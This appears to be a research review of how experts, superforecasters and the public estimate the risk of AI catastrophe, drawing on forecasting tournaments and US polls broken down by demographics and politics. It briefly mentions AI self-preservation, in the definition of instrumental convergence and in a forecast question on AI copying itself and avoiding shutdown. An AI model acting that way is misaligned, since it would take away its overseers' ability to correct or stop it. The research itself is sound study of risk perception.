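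Trust in people who warn about AI matters only if researchers have come across their arguments. Field found that 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Hearing the arguments from a trusted source may have made the other experts more concerned, but experts who were already concerned may instead have read more about the subject.

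Field's survey included an experiment that could help here. He randomly assigned each expert one of four texts and asked for their views before and after reading it. One text was a warning by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. But the texts differed in their arguments as well as their authors, so a bigger change in views after Russell's text could be due to either. With 111 experts, each text would have had only about 28 readers.

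A survey could measure how much protection people expect from institutions by asking for two estimates of catastrophe, one assuming that companies and governments do nothing more about safety and one based on what the respondent expects them to do. Someone who answers 40% and 10% expects institutions to cut the risk by three quarters. Separate questions about the competence and intentions of companies, governments and international bodies would show where that confidence comes from.

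To detect trust in warnings, the survey would also have to ask which scientists respondents trust on AI risk and what probability they think those scientists would give. If people follow the experts they trust, more trust should go with higher estimates among respondents who think those experts are worried, and lower estimates among respondents who think the experts are not. A question about trust in scientists in general would miss this pattern. It might also measure the wrong kind of trust, since US adults view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general (*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*).

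A survey would need about 970 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.09. AI Impacts received more than that in 2023. Showing causation would require an experiment in which every respondent reads the same warning, randomly attributed to an academic, a company or a government agency. Because the arguments would be identical, any difference in how far the estimates moved would come from the source.

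## Do personal traits explain why superforecasters give lower figures than AI experts?

No known study has tested this. Gender and age are probably too weakly related to catastrophe estimates to explain much of the gap, and there are no known figures for superforecasters' politics. Involvement in effective altruism could explain more, but it is hard to separate from concern about AI. The best-known evidence of the gap comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its organisers ran a smaller follow-up in 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed.

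### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In a summary she wrote with the institute, Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for long-run questions the institute rewarded people who accurately predicted other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

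The table shows the median probabilities for 2100. The "experts" in each row are specialists in that danger, so the AI and nuclear rows use different experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
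| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the AI figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals, and a reader quotes the nuclear figures in the discussion below it. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction.

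The institute points out that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But as a ratio, the gap on nuclear extinction was almost as large as the gap on AI extinction. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to do so for biological and nuclear threats, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from a general difference in how people judge extreme risks. People who already fear a particular danger may also be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the experts' figures in every field.

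Few participants changed their minds, despite the incentives. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. That would explain why the gap lasted, but not why the groups started so far apart.

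### What has happened since

The tournament figures are now mainly of historical interest because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and AI then advanced faster than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers four measures of AI progress, including a gold medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and experts 24.6%.

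Overall, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a person saw, which is evidence against the idea that skill alone leads superforecasters to lower estimates. The evidence isn't strong, because 38 questions are few and most participants were fairly good forecasters, which makes any link with skill harder to see.

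The institute found that people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Their accuracy could be a result of their low estimates rather than a cause. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk other people saw. Anyone who gives a high estimate and assumes that others roughly agree will predict badly when most others give low ones.

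Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports participants' answers from May and June 2026. Under the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause one by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

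An estimate that assumed neither scenario would probably fall between those two figures, below the 2022 figure of 12%, even though AI has advanced quickly since then. A likely reason is that the institute now asks different experts. The panel includes economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, and this mix of professions may affect the estimate more than the panel's gender balance does.

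The institute's summary doesn't give a superforecaster median for this question, so it doesn't show whether the old gap persists. It does give both groups' figures for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70% and experts at 62%, so superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to every harm AI might cause. Accidents and cyberattacks of roughly that size have happened before, but human extinction has not, and forecasters who rely heavily on past frequencies would treat the two very differently.

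### What is known about the forecasters

No known analysis relates the tournament participants' forecasts to their gender, age, education or politics, and the institute's summaries don't report these traits. According to the summaries, the experts were more involved with the subject than the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk.

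More is known about the experts on the later panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that respondents to its first survey were 37 years old on average, 78% were men and 77% had a postgraduate degree. Two thirds lived in North America, and 28% had ties to effective altruism. They adjusted the public's answers for party identification but did not adjust the experts' answers for politics.

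They give no similar profile of the panel's 60 superforecasters, so the two groups' profiles cannot be compared. When they adjusted the expert sample to match the people they had invited, the results hardly changed, but those results concerned AI progress and adoption, not catastrophe.

The figure for effective altruism should be interpreted cautiously because Murphy and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition, which counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. People worried about AI tend to choose such work, so a link between this label and high catastrophe estimates would be partly true by definition. Attending a meetup is a cleaner measure, but people may also go because they are already worried about AI.

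### How much could the make-up of the groups explain?

Even without a direct test, simple arithmetic can set rough limits. Let *p*<sub>E</sub> be the share of women among the experts and *p*<sub>S</sub> their share among the superforecasters. Suppose that women give an average estimate of *w* and men an average of *m*, and that these averages are the same in both groups. The experts' average is then *p*<sub>E</sub>*w* + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*m*. Subtracting the same expression for superforecasters leaves

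gap due to make-up = (*p*<sub>E</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub>) × (*w* − *m*).

If the share of women were 20 percentage points higher among the experts than among the superforecasters, and women's estimates were 2 points higher than men's on average, the difference in gender make-up would account for 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 points of the gap between the groups. The actual gap in medians was 2.6 points for extinction and 9.9 for catastrophe.

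The formula can also be used to calculate how large a trait's effect would have to be to explain the gap. If 22% of the tournament's AI experts were women, roughly the share on the later panel, and every superforecaster was a man, women would have to give extinction estimates 12 percentage points higher than men's to produce the 2.6-point gap. That is a large difference, given medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. To produce the gap on catastrophe, women's estimates would have to be 45 points higher. And if superforecasters included a larger share of women than the experts did, a tendency for women to give higher estimates would narrow the gap.

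The same calculation gives a less clear result for effective altruism. The two groups differed by 33 percentage points in meetup attendance, so attendees would need to give extinction estimates about 8 points higher than everyone else to explain the whole 2.6-point gap. This seems possible, since many people in that community take extinction from AI very seriously. For catastrophe, the required difference is 30 points, which is much harder to believe. The 42% attendance figure also covers all 80 experts, and the share among the 32 AI specialists could be different.

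For a trait measured on a scale, such as age, the calculation uses the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. Suppose superforecasters were one standard deviation older than the experts, and age affected catastrophe estimates as much as it affected the risk ratings in Bao's survey (a standardised coefficient of -0.09). If the estimates had a standard deviation of 23 points, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, age would lower the superforecasters' average by about 2 points. In the follow-up study, where the averages are available, the two sides' averages were initially 28 points apart.

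Adding up the results for several traits can exaggerate their combined effect. For example, if people who attend effective altruism meetups also tend to be young, adding an age effect to a meetup effect counts part of the difference twice.

The formula also works only for means, but the tournament's headline figures are medians. Suppose everyone who has attended a meetup puts the chance of extinction at 20% and everyone else puts it at 0.5%. With attendance at 42% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, the means would be 8.7% and 2.3%, and the 6.4-point gap would come entirely from the difference in attendance. Both medians would be 0.5%, because most people in each group have never attended. If attendance among the experts rose from 49% to 51%, their median would jump from 0.5% to 20%, while their mean would rise by only 0.4 points. The comparisons with the tournament's gaps above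 are therefore only a rough guide. A proper calculation would need each participant's forecasts and traits.

### What the follow-up found about worldview and values

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The organisers expected each concerned participant to give a figure above 10%.

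The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how much experts and superforecasters differ in general. The study is useful because the two groups still disagreed after so much discussion.

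Rosenberg and colleagues found that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also gave similar estimates of how likely AI is to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100, with medians of 90% (skeptics) and 88% (concerned). The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from opposite sides.

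The two sides differed more in how they reasoned. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many less intelligent species. The two sides also differed greatly in when they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

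The skeptics also saw a substantial risk that AI would turn out badly in the long run. Their median probability of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

The study didn't measure participants' moral values, but the skeptics' comments don't suggest that they cared less about extinction. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were also asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share despite assigning very different probabilities to an AI catastrophe.

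### Trust and temperament

Confidence in institutions seems to have affected some of the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues list different expectations of how well society will respond to dangerous AI among the main sources of disagreement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave the reaction of policymakers and the public as a reason. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These are only three people explaining their own changes of mind, and they were reacting to events, which is different from having a trusting personality. But this is more direct evidence than any survey of researchers provides, because they were changing actual catastrophe estimates.

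Participants also differed in whose judgement they trusted. A concerned participant, alias Riley, put the risk at 30% but would have halved that estimate if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030. A skeptic, alias Claire, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't have changed her estimate at all. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest important new evidence, though it could also be deference.

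There are only hints that the two groups differed in temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the skeptics may have been more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and a test could easily have missed a real difference, because with 11 people on each side, the groups' average scores would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

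The diligence may be a trait of superforecasters more than of skeptics. On the later panel, Murphy and colleagues found that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44, although the experts were paid twice as much. Yet the two groups made similar forecasts of AI progress, with superforecasters expecting only slightly less. This suggests that whatever makes superforecasters work harder doesn't necessarily make their forecasts differ much from the experts'.

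Personality could also have affected who stayed in the 2022 tournament. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader argued that spending months debating the end of the world is a stranger choice for an academic than for someone who already enters forecasting tournaments, so the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. One participant replied with more ordinary reasons for staying: having promised to, wanting to see more forecasting, and the money. If the reader is right, the experts' 3% would have been lower had the others stayed, and the gap is partly due to who finished the tournament.

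## Do the same traits predict fear of AI catastrophe among the public?

Most of these traits don't predict fear of AI catastrophe among the public. Women, and in most polls younger people, are warier about AI's effects on society, as they tend to be among researchers. But in spring 2026, American men and women were about equally concerned that AI would end the human race, and so were younger and older adults. Politics is the exception, because liberals have become much more concerned about extinction since 2023 and conservatives haven't.

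Almost all of the evidence on the public is about risk perception. Pollsters usually ask people how concerned they are, and nobody can convert an answer of "somewhat concerned" into a probability of catastrophe.

### What the pollsters asked

The most detailed breakdown comes from the polling company YouGov (2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, it asked 1,099 US adult citizens how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

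| Group | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Men | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 15% | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 45–64 | 19% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| White | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
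| Black | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% |
| No college degree | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| Democrats | 21% | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Independents | 15% | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Republicans | 18% | 48% | 35% | 17% |

YouGov weighted the answers to match the US population, which makes the results a little less precise than the number of respondents suggests. With that taken into account, a difference in the share who are concerned is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 8 percentage points between men and women, about 10 between Democrats and Republicans, and 11 or 12 between the youngest and oldest groups.

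The 45% figure measures how many Americans are concerned about extinction, not how many expect it. In an EA Forum discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, one participant objected that the question is ambiguous. People could answer based on how likely they think extinction is, but someone who thinks it almost impossible might still answer "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

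The answers also depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". That is a weaker claim than the one in YouGov's question, so it is easier to be concerned about. Almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave an opinion, whereas 18% told YouGov they weren't sure. The news had also changed between the polls, with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. These differences may all have contributed to the 28-point gap between the two polls, which is larger than any gap between groups in the table.

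The public makes the same logical slip as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, fewer than were concerned about it happening through several specific causes, including AI.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), in the magazine *The Argument*, reports on a poll that did ask about likelihood. It questioned 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. Roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction therefore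 made AI a priority, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Fear of extinction apparently makes almost no difference to how voters rank AI against other issues, which is a reason not to infer beliefs about catastrophe from political priorities. The same caution applies to the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry.

### Gender and ethnicity

Among NLP researchers, women were about 13 points more likely than others to call a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe plausible. In YouGov's poll of the public, women and men differed by one point on extinction. Both estimates are imprecise, so they don't necessarily conflict. The true gap among the public could be as large as 9 points, and the gap among researchers could be close to zero.

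The same respondents did differ by gender on AI's broader effects. Men were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (39% against 23%), and women were more likely to expect a negative one (48% against 40%). Women were also more likely to say that advances in AI made them feel scared (27% against 19%) or overwhelmed (20% against 8%). The gender gap on extinction was 1 point, so a large gap in expectations of a positive effect is not evidence of a gap on extinction.

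Other surveys confirm that women see somewhat more risk in AI generally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 51% of women and 45% of men gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings, while 22% of women and 30% of men rated its benefits to society that highly. The women among Pew's experts also expected less good from AI than the men did, so the gender difference in general attitudes is in the same direction among researchers and the public.

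Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to be "very concerned" about extinction (25% and 27%, against 14%). Both gaps are barely statistically significant. They almost disappear when "somewhat concerned" is included, so ethnicity seems to be related more to how strongly people feel than to whether they are concerned at all. This roughly matches the NLP survey, where people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority were more likely than others to call a catastrophe plausible. US studies have also found that white men, on average, rate many hazards as less risky than other groups do, which is known as the "white male effect". The public's answers only partly fit that pattern, because men as a whole were no less concerned than women.

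### Age

The age pattern in fears of extinction from AI seems to have changed. In YouGov's 2023 polling, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By April 2026, 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group were. Part of the change may be due to method, because in 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were about a cause of extinction only if they had first said it was plausible. If this screened out more older people than younger people, the age gap would differ from the gap in a poll that asked everyone.

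Most of the evidence suggests that younger people are more pessimistic about AI's effects in general. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings, and the share fell steadily with age to 44% among those 65 and over. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a national survey, each of about 1,300 people. In June and July, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The gap on jobs was similar (69% against 50%).

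YouGov's April poll conflicts with this. The youngest and oldest groups were equally likely to expect negative effects on society (44% each), and the oldest were more likely to describe themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI (53% against 39%). Differences in sampling can't fully explain the conflict. YouGov draws its samples from people who volunteer for its panel, while Annenberg uses a panel whose members are selected at random, but Eom and colleagues did not use a random sample either, and their results agree with Annenberg's.

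Younger scientists in Bao's survey saw slightly more risk, and AI Impacts' early-career respondents were more likely to give at least a 5% chance to very bad outcomes. So on ordinary harms, age differences mostly run in the same direction among the public and researchers. On extinction, the 2023 poll matched the early-career pattern but the 2026 poll did not. A closer comparison isn't possible because nobody has published researchers' catastrophe estimates by age rather than career stage.

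### Education and work in technology

In the YouGov poll, 48% of college graduates said they were not concerned about extinction, compared with 32% of people without a degree. Similar shares of the two groups were concerned (43% and 46%), but more than a fifth of non-graduates were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 47% of graduates and 59% of non-graduates were concerned. This 12-point gap is larger than its margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so education is one of the few traits in the poll with a clear link to concern about extinction.

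The link with education doesn't extend to views of AI's risks in general. Eom and colleagues found that about 48% of people with a four-year degree gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings, the same share as those with a high school education or less. More educated people did expect greater benefits (28% against 21%).

Researchers offer no useful comparison by education, because nearly all of them are highly educated. In the UCL survey, 71% had a PhD and another 22% had some other graduate degree. Working with technology doesn't seem to make people less afraid of extinction, which is some evidence against the idea that fear falls as knowledge rises, from people without degrees to graduates to AI researchers. In a larger YouGov poll of 2,177 adults in February and March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about the possibility that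 any technology, not only AI, would end the human race, compared with 41% of everyone. Most of these workers presumably aren't AI researchers, but they should know more than average about computers.

### Party and ideology

In the April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI causing extinction, a gap well within the margin of error. The share was lower among independents (38%), partly because many were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 59% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 49% of independents were concerned. Concern seems to have depended slightly more on whether people belonged to a party than on which party it was.

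The gap was wider a few weeks earlier, when YouGov asked about technology as a whole and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Some of that difference could come from technologies other than AI. In the same poll, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and people with that concern may have been thinking of industry and climate change as well as AI.

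Bao found that liberal AI scientists in the US saw somewhat more social risk than conservative ones. Eom and colleagues found no such difference among the public in 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings. These results suggest that the scientists were, if anything, more politically divided than the public about AI's ordinary risks. But the two surveys are not directly comparable, because Bao asked about ideology and particular harms, while Eom and colleagues asked about party and risk in general. It is not known whether researchers' estimates of catastrophe differ by party.

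Political views also predict attitudes toward AI less well than attitudes toward other scientific subjects. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* uses surveys of a national probability panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Political ideology and media habits predicted the ratings for climate science and science in general much better than those for AI. Ideology and these ratings also explained less of the variance in support for federal funding of AI research than in support for funding climate science or science in general.

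AI scientists got the worst ratings of the three groups, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. So liberals and conservatives agreed about AI, but not because both approved of it. However, the study measured opinions of scientists and their work, and someone could distrust AI scientists without expecting a catastrophe.

### Has AI become more partisan?

Political views now predict concern about AI ending humanity more strongly than they did in 2023, because liberals have become more worried while conservatives have barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

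This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in April. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the gap between liberals and conservatives should usually be larger than the gap between the parties. Opinion may also have shifted between the two 2026 polls.

Even a gap of 17 points leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. If there were as many liberals as conservatives, the correlation between ideology and being concerned would be

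*r* = (0.61 − 0.44) / (2 × √(0.525 × 0.475)) = 0.17,

where 0.525 is the average of the two shares and 0.475 is the rest. Squaring this gives about 3% of the variance. The public's division over extinction is now about as deep as the one Bao found among scientists over social harms, and in the same direction. The calculation leaves out moderates, so the correlation across the whole public is probably weaker.

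Liberals may have become more worried because they dislike how the government is handling AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and that 67% of US adults disapprove of his handling of it. But if people were simply taking their party's side, conservatives should have become less concerned as he resisted a slowdown, and they didn't. Concern among the public as a whole also rose, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in the April 2026 poll.

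Other polls from 2026 show broad agreement that AI is risky. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both Democrats and Republicans were worried. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reported in June that, among 1,007 likely voters, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there is a "serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful.

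That last result deserves somewhat less weight because AIPI, the AI Policy Institute, is an advocacy group, and its statement also said that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed. People who mainly wanted Congress to do its job had a reason to agree even if they didn't expect anyone to lose control. When people had to choose between excitement and concern, the partisan gap was wider, with 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

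Partisan differences are larger on what to do about AI. When AIPI offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. But these answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the alternative was a set of mandatory safety measures, support for the ban fell to 26% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans. Someone who wants AI companies regulated may choose a ban if it is the only restriction offered.

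The Annenberg survey shows how the partisan gap on broader questions changed over four months in 2026:

| Answer | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 to 5 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 to 22 points |
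| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 to 15 points |

None of the gaps between Democrats and Republicans grew over the four months, though that is a short time and changes of two or three points in a gap could easily be chance. Opposition to data centres rose sharply in both parties, slightly more among Republicans. The widest gap was on regulation, which the parties have long disagreed about for other industries too.

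The parties may next divide over how they expect AI to affect the economy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis to sort people into four groups by their pattern of answers. Some people expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better, while others expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money.

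People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on certain systems, while the more hopeful preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining. Dolan reports that these beliefs lined up with existing party preferences, and that Borwein and her colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the division.

The study measured opinion at a single point in time, so it is better evidence that a partisan division exists than that it is growing. It also concerns economic effects. A voter can expect AI to destroy millions of jobs without thinking about extinction, and a politician who campaigned on those job losses might not change the voter's estimate of catastrophe.

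### Trust and attitudes to innovation

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that members of the public who trust science more tend to be less concerned about AI. They surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and asked how worried they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, about eight possible outcomes of AI, including election misinformation, scams, job loss, a robot recommending cancer treatment and robots becoming conscious. None of the eight was extinction, so the results are about worry over mostly ordinary harms.

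The table shows how much two seven-point ratings changed with each trait, holding the other traits fixed. The first three rows give the change for each one-point increase in agreement or trust.

| Trait | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in science | -0.17 | +0.22 |
| Silicon Valley's innovators should have freedom to innovate | -0.17 | +0.38 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | -0.07 |
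| Being a woman | +0.27 | -0.36 |
| Being a Republican | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Being a Democrat | -0.01 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |

The predicted concern rating was about one point lower (6 × 0.17) for people with the most trust in science than for those with the least. Men and women differed by only about a quarter of a point. Party had no detectable link to concern, but holding trust and attitudes to innovation fixed could hide one. For instance, if Republicans were more willing than Democrats to let Silicon Valley innovate freely, that part of any party difference would appear in the second row.

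Palm and colleagues' measure of trust in science is closer to a measure of technology optimism. They asked whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. Someone could trust scientists completely and still give the second answer. If the question is treated as a measure of optimism, the result is in the same direction as that of the NLP survey, where researchers who expected their field to do good were less likely to call a catastrophe plausible.

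The question about caution mentions AI, so its link with concern is partly built into the measure. People who are already worried about AI will naturally want scientists to understand the problems before releasing more of it. Still, people who wanted more caution were only slightly less supportive of developing AI, so people can evidently want scientists to be careful and also want them to continue.

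Eom and colleagues measured attitudes to science more broadly, by combining trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. Among people who scored high on this measure, 37% gave AI's benefits to society one of the top two ratings, compared with 18% of low scorers. Ratings of risk showed no steady trend, with 53% of low scorers, 44% of middle scorers and 48% of high scorers choosing one of the top two ratings. Belief in science as a way of knowing showed nearly the same pattern among the AI scientists in Bao's survey.

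Trust in other institutions is harder to assess. In YouGov's February and March poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US government (50% against 29%) and the military (77% against 47%) to use technology responsibly, and were less concerned that technology would end humanity. This is consistent with trust in government reassuring people, but Democrats had more trust in schools and news organisations, and the parties differ in many other ways. Comparing people with more and less trust within each party would be much more informative.

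The September Quinnipiac poll found that only 24% of US adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73% were concerned about human survival. Half or more of those who trusted the leaders could have been concerned, or almost none, so we can't tell from these totals whether trust made a difference.

### Are researchers less worried than the public?

Researchers are more positive about AI than the public, mainly because they expect greater benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their 2024 survey of researchers with 2023 data from the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency. They report that 28% of the UK public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. Excluding the roughly 15% of the public who took no position, the public figure rises to 33%.

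Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. But when the two groups chose possible negative effects from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social interaction.

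The comparison is not exact, because the researchers worked all over the world and answered a year later. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue, so the researchers' location probably matters little. The time gap is a bigger problem, because opinion can change quickly. In the United States, for example, YouGov found that the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47% in the six months to June 2025.

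Bao, Calice and Brossard also compared US-based AI scientists with the public, and O'Donovan and colleagues report their figures. Among the scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 21.2% and 25.3% of the public. If the sceptical group saw high risks and low benefits, as it did in Bao's dissertation, then about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. The two groups differed more on benefits, which 62% of scientists expected to be high (the 40.9% who saw both plus the 20.6% who were simply positive), compared with 26% of the public.

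People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Palm and colleagues likewise found less concern among people with experience of tools such as ChatGPT. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more willing to use it. We can't learn much about extinction from either explanation, because everyday use is very different from thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and researchers who had thought a lot about such machines gave higher catastrophe estimates than those who had thought little about them.

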